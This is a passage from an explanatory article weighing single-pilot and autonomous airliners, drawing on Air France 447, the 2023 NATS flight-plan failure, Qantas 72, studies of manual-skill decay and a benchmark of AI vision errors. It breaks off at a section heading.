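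Handing over the preparation can also weaken a pilot's understanding of the flight. Harris points out that this understanding builds up gradually, starting with the plan and the notices, and guides what the pilot looks for later. A captain who worked out the fuel has a good idea of how long the aircraft can circle before it must divert, while one who received a finished plan may have to look that up, perhaps at a bad moment.

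Training would change too. Airline pilots now train in pairs in flight simulators, where they practise crew resource management, the skills of sharing work, speaking up and making decisions together. A lone captain would still belong to a team, but the others would be in another building, looking at different displays, and some might not be pilots. An airline would need simulators linked to copies of the ground stations, and exercises in which a ground operator is looking after several aircraft when one of them gets into difficulty. If the harbour pilots worked for the airport, the airline would be rehearsing emergencies with another organisation's staff.

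The hardest gap to fill may be the first officer's job, because it is also an apprenticeship. A captain is responsible for the crew and passengers as well as the flying, and has to sort out problems at destinations away from the airline's main base. First officers learn this by watching captains do it. Regional airlines fly the short routes that would suit a single-pilot aircraft, and many of their first officers are less experienced pilots building up their hours. Harris asks how anyone would become fit to command alone unless the airline also kept some two-pilot flights. Ground jobs are not an obvious substitute, because if harbour pilots need a captain's experience, those posts would take people who are already trained.

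### The operations centre

Much of the reassigned work would go to dispatchers, and European rules are less suited to this than American ones. The FAA tests and certifies dispatchers in subjects including meteorology, navigation, aircraft performance and decision-making. EASA notes in its guidance for airlines, *AMC and GM to Part-ORO* (2022), that its rules do not imply any need for licensed dispatchers.

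In early 2026, EASA proposed stronger rules for staff who help control flights from the ground. According to *Høringstekst* (2026), a consultation paper from Luftfartstilsynet, the Norwegian aviation authority, a new part of the air operations rules would cover the roles, responsibilities, training and qualifications of these staff and their instructors and assessors. EASA's *Draft Annex to draft Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/…* deletes the definition of "flight dispatcher" and introduces the broader term "operations control personnel". An earlier EASA proposal had included a standard minimum qualification for flight operations officers and an advanced one for dispatchers.

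EASA now focuses more on people's duties than on their job titles. According to Halldale's *EASA Puts Operational Control Competence in the Spotlight* (2026), staff with the same duties may have different titles, training and authority across airlines. An EASA spokesperson told Halldale that if an airline does not assign specific tasks and decisions to each role, responsibilities overlap and "lines of accountability will blur".

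EASA wrote these proposals for airlines with two pilots in every cockpit. If uncertainty about who decides what is already a safety concern there, it would matter far more with a lone captain who depended on the operations centre in an emergency. The new rules would supply some of the formal training that Harris thinks European dispatchers would need, though without a licence. They don't create a ground pilot, since the draft definition mentions supporting, briefing and assisting the captain but not taking control of the aircraft.

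### Machines as colleagues

Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, also wants designers to rethink the relationship between people and machines. In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), she argued that "autonomy" is a misleading goal for aviation because the word implies independence, and no controller clears an aircraft for take-off and then lets it fly anywhere. Aircraft, crews and controllers constantly depend on one another. She wants engineers to design for that dependence and judge a machine partly by how well it works in a team.

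Her main complaint is about responsibility. Under US rules, the pilot in command is responsible for the safety of the flight, even from the ground. The pilot can give a machine authority to act, and can take it back, but remains responsible throughout. In practice, the machine operates in its own way while a person tries to spot subtle faults in time and take over at once, often in a situation that the person has rarely practised. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues point out in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA conference paper, that separating authority from responsibility creates work, because whoever is responsible has to keep checking on whoever is acting. The same applies between people, so a lone captain who signs for an engineer's inspection and a dispatcher's load sheet has two more things to worry about.

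Neogi and colleagues note that a 1951 report called people poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general. Pritchett cited the report for the broader view, and Acubed used similar research to argue for removing the pilot. But if people are bad only at sitting and watching, designers can give them something to do instead of taking the job away. Pritchett suggests letting machines handle routine radio calls and broad system checks, while pilots keep flying enough to stay skilled and alert. That is almost the opposite of the usual approach, which automates the flying first.

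She also wants a machine to adapt when goals change, announce what it is doing and why in terms a busy pilot can grasp, and ask for help as it nears its limits. Over Iowa, such a machine might tell the captain before turning that it proposed to pass south of the storms, that this would use most of the spare fuel, and that it could not judge whether the gap would stay open.

Asking for help is by far the hardest of these to build, because a brittle system may have no means of detecting that it has left the conditions it was designed for. Redesigning the team also carries risks. Neogi and colleagues found little research that would let designers predict the effects of changing who does what, especially in situations nobody had planned for. So redesigning the system first should include trying out the new roles on a small scale, while two pilots are still aboard to catch mistakes.

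### Whether passengers would board

Surveys suggest that the public has become more willing to fly without pilots, though the results vary widely. In the studies that Harris collects, 10.5% of respondents in 2003 would have flown in a pilotless aircraft. By 2015, 34.8% said they might, and by 2021 the figure was 69%. An Ipsos poll for the pilots' union ALPA, reported in 2019, found that only 18 to 27% were willing, depending on how much cheaper the ticket was. A 2019 survey that Harris helped to write found that 50% were willing to fly on single-pilot airliners.

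It would be odd if more people really preferred an empty cockpit to one with a single pilot. The surveys asked different people different questions, and it is easy for people to say they might do something. Nobody knows what passengers would do at the gate or after the first accident. EASA is preparing a public survey on artificial intelligence in aviation, but the five scenarios described in Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* include self-taxiing aircraft but not single-pilot airliners.

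### How much of this autonomy would remove

A developer can object that most of these problems come from moving the second pilot to the ground. If the aircraft did the second pilot's work, the airline would not need harbour pilots at every airport, or linked simulators to train with them, and a lost data connection would matter much less.

Harris accepts much of this. He expects the highly autonomous version to need fewer ground staff and cause airlines fewer organisational problems. It could also fly to small airfields that have no harbour pilot. But it would take longer to develop and be harder to certify. An aircraft that depends on ground pilots uses more familiar technology, although regulators would probably want a safety case for the ground organisation as well.

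Pilots also seem to prefer the autonomous version. *Single pilot concept of operations*, a 2025 study in *The International Journal of Aerospace Psychology*, combined records of 47 accidents and 237 incidents in small single-pilot jets with expert interviews and a survey of 100 airline pilots. The airline pilots generally disliked single-pilot airliners, but both they and the pilots of small jets preferred a highly automated aircraft to an on-demand second pilot on the ground, probably because a machine on board is always there and has followed the whole flight. Their preference does not make the automated aircraft safer, however. The hazards in the study came mainly from having no second person to monitor the flight, share the workload and check decisions, and a machine would have to do all three well.

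More autonomy in the air would also leave some of the work on the ground unchanged. Somebody would still have to inspect the aircraft, verify the load and accept legal responsibility for the flight. As long as one pilot remains aboard, the airline must also find captains with enough experience to fly alone. Removing the last pilot would solve that problem, but Wisk's design still has supervisors on the ground, and a pilot on the ground talked to the controllers when a Caravan crossed the United States. Much of the cost would depend on how many aircraft each such person could look after on a bad day, as it does with harbour pilots.

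Harris suggests that airlines could begin with ground pilots and use the experience to develop the autonomy that would later replace most of them. Airlines would then not have to wait for a machine that can do everything. But they would have to pay for ground stations, simulators and a new profession that they hoped to shrink, which would be hard to justify unless the first version already saved money.

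## The case for keeping skilled people on board

A ground pilot can help only while the data link works, and an autonomous aircraft can handle only what its designers equipped it for. Pilots' unions, with some support from researchers who study cockpits, therefore want to keep skilled people on the aircraft. They don't object to the autopilot, but they think a crew and a machine together are safer than a machine alone because the two usually fail for different reasons.

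### A backup that fails differently

Engineers protect a critical system by duplicating it. An Airbus A330, for example, has three sources of airspeed, so it can lose one without harm. But copies are exposed to common-cause failure, where one problem disables them all. An error in a program is present in every computer that runs it, and ice that blocks one airspeed probe may block all three. Pilots fail for different reasons, such as fatigue, distraction and illness. If these are independent of the causes of machine failure, crew and machine will seldom fail at the same moment.

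So far this is an argument about robustness, since designers know that probes and computers fail. People may also supply resilience, because they can drop a rule that no longer makes sense. In 2010, an engine burst on a Qantas A380 near Singapore, and the debris damaged hydraulic, electrical and structural systems in the wing. Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the brittleness problem*, a paper from Delft University of Technology, notes that the cockpit display listed 53 faults, while a hard training exercise might include two or three. The crew worked through the procedures, but what probably helped most was concentrating on what still functioned instead of on what had failed. They landed safely. (Three extra experienced crew members happened to be aboard, so this is hardly evidence for smaller crews.)

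Dropping a rule can also be fatal. In 2014, the crew of an AirAsia A320 received the same rudder warning four times in one flight. After the fourth, the captain reset two flight computers by using their circuit breakers, a procedure Airbus did not list as permitted in the air. Investigators suspected that he had learned to do this from maintenance work on the ground. After the reset, the crew had to fly by hand with fewer automatic protections, and the aircraft rolled, stalled and crashed. Both crews improvised, but in Mohrmann's reading the AirAsia crew acted on a new idea without first checking it.

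A pilot on board can also feel vibration, smell smoke and look out at the wing, whereas a ground pilot has only the sensor data sent over the link. The pilot on board would also be in any crash, which is a strong reason to be careful. However, this does not make the pilot more skilled, and a developer can reply that a computer does not need a motive to fly carefully.

### The arithmetic of recovery

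A hypothetical example shows how much a human backup could reduce accidents. Suppose the automation has a failure that would destroy the aircraft once in every 100,000 flying hours. If the crew recovers from 99% of these failures, there is one accident in every 10 million hours. If the crew recovers from only 90%, accidents are ten times as frequent, at one in every million hours.

The recovery rate is the share of machine failures from which the crew can recover, and it can be much lower than a pilot's reliability on an average day. A pilot may fly for thousands of hours without a serious mistake and still do badly when the automation fails, because the weather may be bad, the instruments misleading and several alarms sounding at once. So neither the human-error percentages that developers quote nor pilots' long safe careers measure the recovery rate.

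Pilots also cause accidents in aircraft that are working properly. With a 90% recovery rate, the imaginary crew prevents nine accidents per million hours, so removing the pilots would make flying safer only if they caused more than nine. If engineers made the machine ten times more reliable, the crew would prevent only 0.9 accidents per million hours, and removing it would make flying safer if it caused more than that. Only records of real rescues and errors can show whether crews prevent more accidents than they cause.

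Better machines may also weaken the crew's skills. Suppose the tenfold improvement left pilots so out of practice that their recovery rate fell from 99% to 90%. The combined rate would be one accident in 10 million hours, the same as before the improvement.

### The ironies of automation

The main objection to relying on a human backup is that watching a machine is poor preparation for taking over from it. The classic statement of this objection is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, observed that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. People are then left to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

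In her account, physical skill fades first. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of monitoring, the expert may perform like a beginner, which makes it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from the operator's clumsy correction.

Operators also forget knowledge they don't use. Even an operator who remembers how the plant works may not know its current state. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over at once doesn't have that time. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

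She accepted, as Acubed does, that people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor for these events, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, so at that moment they should be more skilled and less busy than average. Many industrial plants can avoid the problem by shutting down automatically, but an aircraft in the air cannot. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the greatest spending on training, which is a problem for an airline that bought the automation to save money.

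She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. About three decades later, the review *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Neither work measured how much skill airline pilots lose.

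### What sixteen pilots had forgotten

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this in a NASA simulator with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The researchers varied how much automation each pilot could use. Another 747 pilot sat in the second seat and carried out routine tasks on request, but was told not to offer advice or point out problems.

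Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot where to steer) switched off. Even so, the group's manual flying skills had faded little. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases with everything automated and in 7 of 48 with neither aid, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

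The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had learned early in their careers and none had practised recently. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

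Next, the researchers secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. When one altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed the faulty instrument until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Then a simulated blockage made every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen pilots followed the false speed until the control column shook, the 747's warning that it is close to stalling. Half the group sorted out the problem after no more than two such warnings, but the others had between four and 13.

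An experimenter asked 16 pilots what they were thinking about roughly every two minutes during normal flying. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer on and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and had more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they think about something else. That is plausible, but less capable pilots may daydream more, and the sample is too small to separate the two explanations.

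The study also did not test these pilots before their years with automation, so it inferred the decline instead of measuring it. A 1971 experiment supports the inference: pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost much of their memory for procedures. The colleague in the second seat was also silent. Two pilots who were free to talk might have caught many of these errors, so the results apply more to a lone pilot than to a normal crew.

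Experiments of this size are too small to establish the recovery rate used in the arithmetic. Even if all 16 pilots had handled the airspeed fault perfectly, the true rate could still have been as low as 83%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take about 300 pilots with no failures.

### Air France 447

An Air France A330 had the same kind of fault on 1 June 2009, while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, published its final report in 2012, after searchers had recovered the flight recorders from the Atlantic floor. The aircraft carried three pilots because the flight was long. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud.

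At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes and made their readings unreliable. The automatic thrust control then disconnected too. The flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Pilots lower the nose to recover from a stall, but the pilot flying took the controls and raised it to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The other co-pilot noticed the loss of airspeed readings and asked several times for a descent, but neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure.

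The aircraft climbed and slowed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously, and the pilot flying applied full power but kept raising the nose. The speed readings were all correct again about a minute after the first failure, too late to prevent the stall. When the captain returned about half a minute later, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died. BEA concluded that the crew never understood they were in a stall.

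The cockpit's design made the problem harder to understand. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed but displayed no clear message about it. The flight director vanished and reappeared, sometimes with a cue to raise the nose. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings that triggered it. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, the pilot apparently reacted by raising the nose, which stopped the warning.

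The failures of the crew and the automation were linked that night, because the ice that disconnected the autopilot also deprived the pilots of their airspeed readings. Being on board gave them physical cues, but these were ambiguous. The aircraft was probably shaking from the stall, and the pilots' training had linked such shaking with flying too fast as well as too slowly. The captain's return to the cockpit also illustrates Bainbridge's point that it takes time to understand what a process is doing. The same would apply to any pilot who was asleep when the trouble began.

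BEA's simulation showed that if the pilot had left the controls alone in the first minute, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but its height would have changed little. The crash therefore resulted mainly from the pilot's reaction to the autopilot's disconnection, not from the disconnection itself. A calmer response would probably have left time to find the procedure.

Other crews have handled the same failure well. BEA studied 13 further cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and the closely related A340s. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. These cases don't give a reliable recovery rate, because BEA could study only events with enough data, and the failures were fairly short. BEA also found no sign that any of the 13 crews had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The manufacturer, the airline and the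 regulators had counted on pilots to recognise the fault and use that procedure. Pilots weren't doing so, and nobody dealt with the problem because flights kept ending safely.

The two co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to use the airspeed procedure there. They fit Bainbridge's prediction about later generations better than they fit the image of an old expert whose skills had faded through disuse. The procedure consists largely of holding a set nose angle and a set thrust, which a computer could do without being startled. That is a fair argument for automating the response to this failure, which engineers had foreseen, but it does not help with a failure they had not foreseen.

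Responsibility for the crash is still disputed. In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both in 2023, but the presiding judge said it had ignored the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. The French pilots' union welcomed the judgment in SNPL's *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), arguing that the accident could not be reduced to an isolated human error. dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026) reports that both companies have consistently blamed the pilots and plan to appeal. The ruling concerns criminal liability and does not settle whether a better-trained crew or a better machine would have been the surer remedy.

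### Keeping pilots ready to take over

The obvious answer to the problem Bainbridge raised is practice. She suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. The BEA recommended compulsory, regular exercises in flying by hand close to a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. Casner and colleagues think steering by hand while following the flight director probably isn't enough, because the display leaves pilots much less to work out for themselves. They suggest more practice without it, and frequent exercises in navigation and diagnosis, which pilots may be able to do on an ordinary computer.

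Crews' practice has to include surprises. In the simulator study, pilots who said they had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings at their airlines did no better with the three faults than those who hadn't, perhaps because airlines keep rehearsing the same few failures. Bainbridge pointed out that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody knows about. She wanted trainers to teach general problem-solving strategies, and thought it ironic to drill people in following instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

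Designers can also keep pilots involved, as Pritchett proposes. Bainbridge wanted computers to make decisions in ways and at a pace that people could follow, even if that made them less efficient. She also thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because people may not notice a machine getting slowly worse. Mohrmann, by contrast, wants systems to hand over control more gradually, so that the crew has time to think. A machine could do both by alerting the crew early and handing over control slowly, provided it can detect the problem.

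Help from a computer can make operators perform worse. This happened in an experiment Bainbridge cites, because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and now had to check the computer as well. Casner and colleagues doubt that people can get much better at monitoring a system that rarely fails. If they are right, that strengthens Pritchett's case for giving pilots real work.

Mohrmann thinks the crew and the aircraft together have become brittle. Reliable machines and strict adherence to procedure have made flying very safe, but they have also left pilots with little experience of situations that no procedure fits. Aircraft have also become harder to understand. Mohrmann proposes a new version of the pilot's role, called "Airmanship 2.0", in which a crew facing something odd first assumes it does not fully understand the situation. The crew runs checklists partly to learn more,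 and switches to a standard response once one clearly fits. Mohrmann considers this safer than treating a puzzling situation as a familiar one and discovering the mistake later.

Pilots would have to learn to steady themselves after a shock and to give up a mental picture that no longer matches the evidence. On Air France 447, that would have meant pausing before pulling on the controls. But Mohrmann tests the idea against accidents whose causes are already known, and reports no trial comparing crews trained this way with others. This approach also demands more mental effort than following a procedure, so a crew that handled every warning this way would soon be overloaded. Mohrmann does not reject smaller crews outright, but warns that losing one pilot at least halves the crew's ability to make sense of a surprise and leaves nobody to challenge a mistaken idea.

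### The unions' campaign

On 6 December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) announced it was joining Safety Starts with 2, a campaign to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck of every passenger aircraft. ALPA leads the campaign with the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations. According to the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, this is the first time that workers from across aviation, including cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers, have worked together on the issue. The ITF is acting on a resolution that unions representing nearly 16.5 million transport workers adopted in Marrakech in October 2024. The resolution directs the ITF to oppose eMCO and any later reduction in crew requirements.

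ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, gives three reasons for having two pilots. They check each other's work, they share the load when something goes wrong, and one can take over if the other is incapacitated. The ITF says it accepts new technology that supports a two-pilot crew but not technology that replaces one of the pilots.

The unions also have jobs to protect. Sara Nelson, who chairs the ITF's civil aviation section, calls reduced crews "cost-cutting dressed up as progress" and links them to short staffing among cabin crew, ground crews and controllers. Smaller crews would leave the unions with fewer members and less bargaining power. Bainbridge noticed something similar in factories, where workers whose jobs had shrunk to monitoring insisted on high pay as the last sign of their old status. These interests don't make the safety argument wrong, any more than Airbus's interest in selling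 aircraft makes its test results wrong. But a union that has resolved to oppose every future cut will find it hard to change its position if the evidence changes.

Nelson's claim that "one pilot means no backup" is too strong for extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), because the resting pilot could return, though perhaps not quickly enough. It fits single-pilot airliners better, although their designers would offer a machine or a ground pilot as the backup. The recovery calculation supports keeping a skilled person on board, but it does not show that there must be two. Whether a second pilot is needed depends on how often that pilot catches what the first one misses. On Air France 447, two pilots and then three failed to recognise the stall.

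## How automatic systems fail outside their design assumptions

When conditions fall outside its design assumptions, an automatic system can hand control to the crew, shut down completely, or carry on with false information and give no sign of trouble. On Air France 447, the airspeed readings disagreed, so the computers stopped using them and left the flying to the pilots, who at least knew that something was wrong.

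How an automatic system fails depends largely on what its designers assumed. They may have assumed that every input would fit a case they had programmed, that the backup would survive whatever stopped the main system, or that a sensor reading was correct if it passed certain checks. With software that learns from examples, they assume that later conditions will resemble the examples.

### One flight plan from Los Angeles

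On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, the UK's automatic flight-plan processing system failed. NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK, investigated the failure, and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, appointed an independent panel to do the same. The panel published its findings in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

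An airline's flight plan describes the route as a series of waypoints, which are named positions on the map. For flights through European airspace, the plan goes to Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across the continent. Eurocontrol converts it to a standard format, adds waypoints and forwards it to the countries on the route. A program at NATS's control centre in Swanwick then picks out the British part of the route for the controllers.

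At 8:32 that morning, the program received a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris Orly that complied fully with international rules. The program found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace and began looking for the point where it would leave. It would accept only a waypoint that also appeared in the airline's original plan. Eurocontrol had added the first two candidates, SITET and ETRAT, so the program rejected them. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain.

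The program now had a route that left British airspace before entering it. It registered a critical error, disconnected itself from the controllers' system and went into maintenance mode. Its designers had intended this response, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers.

More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another, so a duplicate alone could not have caused the failure. NATS lists six conditions that had to coincide for the program to fail. For example, the two waypoints had to lie on opposite sides of British airspace, and the real exit point had to be missing from the airline's original plan. The program had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018, and FlightGlobal quotes NATS as certain that nobody had filed this exact plan before.

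NATS had anticipated duplicate codes, and its design guide described logic that would have dealt with them. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, used the guide to write the detailed requirements but left this logic out of the code, partly because the coding proved more complex than expected. NATS then tested the program's overall output on large numbers of real and simulated plans, but nobody had specified a test with the combination that would have exposed the missing logic, and none of the plans contained it.

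The original 2018 software also lacked the rule about duplicates, but it had a separate check that would have detected that the route made no sense, sent that one plan to a person and carried on with the rest. The supplier left this check out when it rewrote the software in 2021. NATS learned only in June 2024 that the check had ever existed. The record of 15 million plans was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because the plans processed before 2021 had gone through a materially different program.

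The lost check would have set aside an absurd route whatever the cause, so it did not depend on foreseeing this combination of circumstances. NATS is right that no one can test every combination. The CAA panel also thinks the design should have isolated the bad plan. NATS replies that the software could not tell whether one plan was at fault or many, so stopping was the safest choice. Stopping did work for safety alone, as the failure led to no reported safety incident, but only because NATS could keep aircraft on the ground while it repaired the system.

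### A backup with the same fault

NATS's backup computer took over at once, received the same plan, went through the same steps and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

The primary and backup computers had separate power supplies and data feeds and stood in separate rooms. NATS wanted the backup mainly to protect against a fire or an electrical fault, and this separation did that. But both computers ran the same software on the same kind of hardware, so one error could stop both. The supplier agreed that, in hindsight, the design should not have let the backup receive the data that had just stopped the primary.

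An independently written backup would have reduced the risk. NATS uses such backups in some of its most critical systems, including radar and radio, but considered one too expensive for flight plans. Neither NATS nor the supplier knew of any other air traffic service that used one for flight plans. The fault arose during coding, so a second team might well have avoided it, but if the mistake had been in NATS's design guide, both teams would probably have copied it.

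That left staff typing in flight plans by hand. Swanwick had seven terminals for this, and staff could enter about 60 plans an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800 in a busy hour. NATS calculated that reaching 80% of the automatic system's capacity would take about 200 extra staff in the busiest seven months of the year, at an annual cost of £10.75 million, and that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors. The panel accepted that this was not worth doing. When an automatic system fails, people can keep the service safe, but they may not be able to handle the usual volume of traffic.

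### Six hours of repairs

Restarting the program at 8:59 did not help, because the plan was still at the front of a queue in another system. That system passed messages to the program and deleted each one only after the program confirmed processing it. Every time the engineers reconnected the two systems, the same plan arrived and the program stopped again. They had created a separate queue to hold back new messages, but they didn't know that the plan was outside it.

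The engineers on site had broad knowledge of many systems. The specialist for this one was on call at home because of the holiday and had to drive in through heavy traffic after remote attempts to fix the problem failed. The specialist arrived at 11:47 and tried restarting the hardware, but that failed too. NATS did not contact its most expert engineer on the system until 11:53, or the supplier until 12:39. The supplier had built both systems and understood how they interacted. By 12:58, its engineers had told NATS how to isolate the message, although they still did not know what was wrong with it.

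Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after the failure. Until then, controllers relied on a four-hour store of flight data that was going out of date. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. It lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

The CAA estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 had delays of over three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some passengers did not get home until the end of the week. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

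People eventually solved a problem that no procedure covered, which supports keeping skilled people in the system. But the knowledge they needed was spread across several engineers and two companies. NATS's investigation described keeping an up-to-date map of all its connected systems as "effectively impossible" and classed this as a minor finding, but the panel considered it a major one. People probably cannot be a dependable last resort for a system that nobody fully understands.

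### How Qantas 72 pitched down

The program at Swanwick at least rejected a result that made no sense, but on 7 October 2008 the computers on a Qantas A330 acted on one. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reported its investigation of the case in *In-flight upset* (2011).

The aircraft was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. Three units on board supplied its other systems with data such as speed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). One unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, in all its data. The investigators think its processor probably paired the value of one measurement with the label of another, so an altitude, for example, could be sent labelled as an angle of attack.

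The autopilot disconnected, and the crew began receiving many warnings, most of them false. Two minutes after the first spikes, the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down. The movement injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened, and people who were unbelted or out of their seats fared much worse.

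Airbus had expected occasional false sensor readings, which is one reason the aircraft carried three units. If one angle of attack differed sharply from the others, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. A single spike would be over by then. But if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers returned to live readings, they treated it as a real measurement. The false angle implied that the wing was close to a stall, so the computers lowered the nose, which would have been sensible if the reading had been true.

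The design could handle a single spike but not two with that spacing. The other two units worked normally throughout. Comparing three sources is still far safer than trusting one, as two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX later showed, but the comparison depends on assumptions about how sensors fail.

The ATSB describes the method as generally very effective. Qantas 72 was the only known case of this weakness pitching an aircraft down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. The data unit was known to have produced spikes like these only three times in over 128 million hours of operation. Testing was very unlikely to find the problem by chance, because a hundred aircraft flying day and night would need about 32 years to accumulate 28 million hours. An engineer might have found it by asking what would happen if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended.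 Airbus has since redesigned the method.

A stricter test for sensor data leads to fewer false commands but more sudden handovers, including some when the data was good. A looser test has the opposite effect. Making the computers quicker to reject suspicious data does not fully solve the problem, because Air France 447 crashed after its computers had rejected such data. How strict the test should be depends on who or what is there to take over.

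### Software that learns from examples

In both cases, investigators could eventually identify the missing or inadequate rule. A camera system that recognises runways usually has no rules describing what a runway looks like. Engineers mark the runway in many pictures, and a training program adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's answers match the marks. The design assumptions are in the choice of pictures, which is why most of the flights in Airbus's automatic landing project were made only to collect video.

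Suppose a system learns to recognize runways from pictures taken mainly in dry, daylight conditions, and the aircraft arrives in Denver after a snowfall. Snow covers the runway markings, while a freshly cleared taxiway beside it looks much more like the runways in the training pictures. The system may pick the taxiway with a high confidence score, because its training didn't teach it to distinguish unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones. Engineers call this mismatch between the training data and later conditions a distribution shift. Adding snowy pictures can make the system robust to snow, but won't necessarily help with low sun on wet concrete or a runway that workers have half repainted.

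General AI models learn from enormous collections of text and images and can answer questions on almost anything. Their training is far broader than a runway detector's, but they still make odd mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could test whether a model that answered one correctly would also answer the others correctly.

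The best five models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86%. Weaker models did much worse. Across all 18 models, the gap between getting a group of variants right at least once and getting it right every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

Much of the fall for the best models may be simple arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), which is not far above the measured 86%. This is hardly reassuring, because it suggests that the errors are scattered. The top five models succeeded at least once in every group of questions, so there was no group they could not do at all. A designer can keep an aircraft away from snow if its cameras always fail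 there, but it is much harder to plan around occasional failures on tasks the system usually does well.

Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. That matters for a pilotless aircraft, which needs something to replace the pilot's eyes. However, Kelly and colleagues tested everyday questions, not driving or flying, and chose them partly because a wrong answer would be surprising. Their error rates therefore don't apply to a runway camera. Leading models also made significant progress on the test over the previous six months, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

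Software reading an aircraft's camera also gets many more chances to be right than a model answering a question. If the camera takes 30 pictures a second and the software misreads one, it can use the other 29 to correct the error. But if snow covers the runway, it covers it in all 30 pictures. Repetition protects against independent errors but does little against a persistent cause. Similarly, a second computer could not help NATS because the same flight plan stopped both. A whole fleet can share such a weakness too, as robotaxis did when a power cut put out a city's traffic lights.

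### Whether general models would cope better

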